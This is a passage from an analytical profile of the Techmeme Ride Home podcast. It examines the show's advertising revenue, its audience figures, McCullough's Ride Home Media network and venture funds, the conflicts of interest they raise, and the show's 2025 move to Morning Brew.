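Techmeme supplied the name, as well as the ranked page and commentary that McCullough started from each morning. Anyone can read that page for free, and he never mentions private access or help from Techmeme's editors with the script. So he was paying for the name, and he thought it was worth the money. He credits the name with the press coverage of the launch and with helping to attract guests such as Chris Dixon of Andreessen Horowitz. He said he still paid Rivera because he "stood on his shoulders".

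McCullough later made a similar arrangement with Jason Kottke, who runs one of the oldest blogs on the web. Kottke recalls in *Introducing the “Kottke Ride Home” Podcast* (2020) that he had been considering a podcast but could not get interested enough to host one, and that McCullough then approached him about collaborating. Kottke told his readers that the podcast and the site would operate independently. Rivera had offered no such explanation in 2018. When he marked Techmeme's twentieth anniversary in September 2025, weeks after the podcast changed its name, he wrote at length about the site's history and its other services but did not mention the show.

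## The Ride Home as a business, and its move to Morning Brew

The revenue McCullough shared with Rivera came mainly from two adverts in each episode. Podcast advertisers usually pay per thousand downloads, which count files delivered rather than people who listened. McCullough told Metacast in November 2022 that he had never sold an advert on the Ride Home for less than $30 per thousand.

He usually promised advertisers 50,000 downloads, the low end of his audience, so that he would not owe them anything if an episode fell short. At that number, an advert cost about $1,500. He ran two adverts in each of about 22 episodes a month, which brought in $66,000 if they all sold. By comparison, his advance for *How the Internet Happened*, which took six years to write, was $50,000. He earned it back, which he says fewer than one per cent of authors do.

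Twelve sold-out months would bring in $792,000, from which the advertising network took 30 per cent of the revenue from the adverts it sold, and Rivera took his percentage. McCullough said the show could make half a million dollars in a good year, which is about right if he meant income after those cuts, with nearly every slot sold. In late 2022, for the first time in almost five years, he was selling only about half his slots.

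The show was valuable because many companies want to reach its audience of engineers and managers in Silicon Valley, and because it came out often. A weekly show with the same audience would have less than a quarter as many adverts to sell. McCullough told Metacast that the Internet History Podcast had roughly 400,000 downloads a month at its peak, but many of those came from people working through old episodes.

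When a slot didn't sell, he often reran a recent client's advert for free. Advertisers who got good results were more likely to renew, and some stayed for three years.

He filled other gaps with adverts that the hosting company inserts when a listener's app requests the file. McCullough's own adverts are part of the recording, so everyone hears the same ones, but two people can get different inserted adverts in the same episode. Megaphone, which now hosts the show, can choose inserted adverts by the listener's device, approximate location or even local weather, according to Podnews. It can also check whether a device that downloaded an episode later visited the advertiser's website. McCullough could set what share of the slots to fill with inserted adverts, and he kept it low because they earned him only about $8 per thousand.

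He also sold a version without adverts for $5 a month. An ordinary listener who downloaded every episode would get 44 adverts a month, earning him about $1.32 at his usual rate, so each subscriber brought in almost four times as much before payment fees. He has not said how many people subscribed. Subscribers insisted that he keep the advertisers' links in the show notes because they found useful software through them.

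### How many people listened

The show had over 30,000 regular listeners by June 2019, according to Owens, who called it a "six-figure business virtually overnight". In 2022 McCullough put the daily audience at 50,000 to 70,000. In an interview that Metacast published in January 2023, he said the show had 1.7 million downloads a month, though the accompanying notes put the figure at over a million.

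Ride Home Media's AdvertiseCast listing, saved in May 2024, gives 45,000 downloads per episode. Over 21 weekdays that makes 945,000 a month, and a few weekend episodes would take the total past a million, which roughly agrees with Metacast's notes. McCullough's figure of 1.7 million is harder to reach, because it would take 24 or 25 episodes, all at the top of his range.

He has also told investors in his venture capital fund that 70,000 people had listened reliably "for five years". That can't be right if the show had little more than 30,000 regular listeners in its second year. The AdvertiseCast figure is probably the safest, since its purpose was to show advertisers what they were paying for. It is also below the 50,000 he had been promising them 18 months earlier, which may mean the audience had shrunk a little.

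The same listing describes the audience as 40 per cent software developers, designers and engineers, 30 per cent managers, and 20 per cent venture capitalists and other investors. The audience was 89 per cent male, with a median age of 40.

### Ride Home Media

By June 2019 McCullough was planning to turn the show into a network. He pitched the idea to Andrew Wilkinson, a listener: for whatever subject interested you, a trusted person would catch you up every day. Wilkinson's investment company, Tiny, put $1 million into Ride Home Media, and Wilkinson announced the investment in Never Enough on 9 December 2019.

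Wilkinson compared the shows to franchises. Ride Home Media would choose the subjects, promote the podcasts, sell the advertising and supply a standard format. The hosts would make the episodes for a production fee and a share of the revenue. He imagined programmes for options traders and Fortnite players, and hoped that dozens or even hundreds of writers would eventually make a living this way.

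He claimed that a show would need only 30,000 listeners to be profitable for the network and pay its host a six-figure income. He had just invested in the company, but the arithmetic is not absurd. At McCullough's prices, 30,000 downloads a day would bring in about $475,000 a year if every advert sold, or half that if half did.

But the Ride Home itself had reached roughly 30,000 by June 2019, and it had the help of Techmeme's name and an audience that software companies would pay extra to reach. A new programme about celebrities had neither advantage. Wilkinson wrote that McCullough had "already proven" the model outside technology with Election Ride Home, which covered the 2020 US presidential election, but he gave no audience or revenue figure for it.

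Celeb News Ride Home launched on the day of the announcement. Neither show seems to have lasted long. A 2024 Apple listing of Ride Home Media's podcasts includes a politics programme last updated on 16 March 2020 and an entertainment news programme last updated on 30 April. These are almost certainly the same two shows. If so, the celebrity show ran for less than five months, and the election show stopped more than seven months before the election.

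The dates suggest that the pandemic contributed, since people stopped commuting and many companies cut their advertising, but this is a guess, as neither McCullough nor Wilkinson has given a reason. McCullough had not given up on the model, because the collaboration with Jason Kottke began the same year. But the network never reached hundreds of hosts, and he did not mention it when he described his career to Metacast in 2022.

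### The Ride Home Fund

McCullough next tried to build on the podcast with an investment fund, which he seems to have started in 2021. He had seen other people with large technology followings raise money through AngelList, a platform that handles the paperwork for small venture capital funds. At the end of an episode he asked whether anyone would invest with him, and 150 people said yes within 24 hours. In the first year, 77 of them put in $2.7 million, an average of about $35,000 each, and he invested it in 24 companies.

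It is a rolling fund, so it raises new money every quarter. Investors must commit at least $5,000 a quarter for at least four quarters, according to *Ride Home Fund*, McCullough's page for prospective investors. The fund mostly backs very young companies and aims to invest $75,000 to $250,000 in each. McCullough receives 20 per cent of any profits and a management fee of 2 per cent a year for ten years, which investors pay over the first four years. On those terms, the first year's $2.7 million would bring him $540,000 in fees, about as much as the podcast made in a good year, before subtracting any fees he waives to cover his own required investment.

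The fund has become much smaller since then. It raised $2 million in its second year, a decline McCullough blamed on the downturn in technology. By the time he was inviting investors on his page to start in April 2025, the fund had raised $181,750 in the latest quarter, or about $727,000 a year at that rate. On that page, the fund still promises 20 to 25 investments a year, but these would cost at least $1.5 million at the minimum of $75,000 each.

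In 2023 he started a second fund, for artificial intelligence, with his friend Chris Messina, who invented the hashtag. The Ride Home AI Fund lists Marc Andreessen, Chris Dixon and Dennis Crowley, a co-founder of the location app Foursquare, among its main investors, and links to a TechCrunch report of a $15 million fund. It is unclear whether the partners raised the whole amount.

Founders can usually choose whose money to take, and a small fund has little to offer them compared with a firm like Andreessen Horowitz, so McCullough offers them time on his podcast. Every company he invests in can come on the show for an hour, whenever that would help it most, which he calls "a free option on marketing". He says these appearances have helped companies find investors, senior engineers and their first thousand customers, and that as of October 2022 no founder had turned him down.

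That gives him a stake in how these guests come across, but McCullough sees no conflict. He told Metacast that these interviews were a "win-win-win", because listeners heard founders talk frankly about their problems. At least one recent interview, from May 2026, was clearly labeled. Its title is "Portfolio Profile: Sora", and its notes link to the fund.

Conflicts of interest are harder to handle in the weekday news, because any story can involve a company McCullough partly owns or someone who invested in his AI fund. He has not published a rule for when he leaves such stories out or tells listeners about his interest. Advertisers can raise the same problem. He named the software company Datadog as one of the show's early sponsors, and its co-founder Olivier Pomel has since appeared in a bonus episode.

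### The move to Morning Brew

The notes to the 31 July 2025 episode, *Microsoft Joins The $4 Trillion Club*, promised "the huge podcast announcement" at the end. The trade newsletter Podnews reported in *Ingredients for branded podcast success* that the show would be called Tech Brew Ride Home from 4 August and was "joining Morning Brew's growing podcast portfolio". Tech Brew is Morning Brew's technology publication.

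The item appeared under "Deals", but it gave no terms and did not call the move an acquisition. Neither McCullough nor Morning Brew has published a price or said who sells the advertising or how they divide the money. Tech Brew now calls the show "our podcast", much as Rivera used to write "we". It also says McCullough has been "covering the digital revolution since the dot-com boom", although he was selling resumes during the boom.

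Some signs suggest that he did not simply sell the show. The feed's copyright line names Amalgamated Internets, not Morning Brew, and the website is still ridehome.info. "Portfolio Profile: Sora" came out almost ten months after the move, and if Morning Brew owned the show outright, it would have little reason to let him use the feed to promote his own fund. A licence like the one he had with Techmeme, or a deal for distribution and advertising, would explain this better than a sale.

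The main change for listeners seems to have been the adverts. One reviewer on the podcast database Rephonic, probably writing in autumn 2025, complained that the new ones were longer, lasting from 30 seconds to three minutes, and could appear anywhere. The reviewer had paid for the version without adverts until it was discontinued. It has since come back, and in December 2026 Apple Podcasts was offering Tech Brew Ride Home Plus for $4.99 a month or $49.99 a year, with no adverts and an extra "Omnibus" episode at the weekend.

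No download figure has appeared since the move. The show was 42nd in Spotify's US technology chart in June 2026, according to My Podcast Data. Many people were therefore still listening, but a chart position can't show whether the audience had grown.

The show's slogan is "15 minutes and you're up to date", but its episodes now run longer. Of the 28 weekday episodes that the Metacast app lists between 27 April and 4 June 2026, only one was shorter than 20 minutes. The last five episodes under the Techmeme name, before Morning Brew arrived, already ran from 16 to 22 minutes.

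### An episode from December 2026

The episode "Back To Panic Stations On Encryption?", from about 3 December 2026, is a good example of the current show. Its notes on Apple Podcasts list seven items covering four stories.

The main story was a warning from the US National Security Agency to switch immediately to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in the encryption now in use. McCullough listed *The Wall Street Journal*'s report, a statement in which Anthropic, Google and other companies backed the official advice, and a comment by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda that the warning was "not business as usual". He was still using the method he described in 2022.

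The next two items covered testimony to Congress by Nvidia's top lawyer, which one congressman said contradicted what Jensen Huang had told House committee leaders the day before. The last two stories were Amazon's purchase of another 120 rocket launches for its satellites and a review of earbuds that use AI to take notes.

Four of the seven items are directly about AI or its effects. The two on Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, are borderline, and the one on rocket launches is unrelated. The other three recent episodes on Apple's page are similar. Of the 27 items in all four episodes, 17 are directly about AI, seven are about Huang's troubles at Nvidia, and three are about neither.

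The show's focus on AI predates its move to Morning Brew. The podcast app Podimo still shows the notes for 31 July 2025, under the Techmeme name, and at least four of that day's seven items were about AI.

McCullough also still seems to choose his stories from Techmeme. In July 2025 his notes mostly listed articles under the publications' own headlines. The notes from December 2026 use long, one-sentence summaries, often beginning with "Sources:", as Techmeme's editors do. If he is copying their summaries, the notes look more like Techmeme now than when the show carried its name. But the wording can't show which of the site's top stories he left out.

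AI also comes up in the weekend episodes. In May 2026 McCullough spent most of an hour and a half discussing how he and a guest named Chris, presumably Messina, used it. He had been getting up at three in the morning for a month to build software by describing what he wanted to an AI model. A few years earlier he had tried a synthetic copy of his voice for parts of the show and found it "all right" but not ideal. One of Rephonic's reviewers, who can't stand his real voice, would like AI to present the whole programme.

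McCullough, whose book has chapters on the dot-com era, has also brought his interest in bubbles to the subject. He interviewed the investor Paul Kedrosky for a bonus episode called "Could AI Spending Blow Up The Economy?" In November 2022, when cryptocurrency was crashing, he told Metacast that he had long thought it was wrong to compare crypto with the dot-com bubble, because the dot-com crash took the whole stock market down and the crypto crash had not. He changed his mind when he saw that this made little difference to people working in the affected industry, where the money could disappear just as completely.
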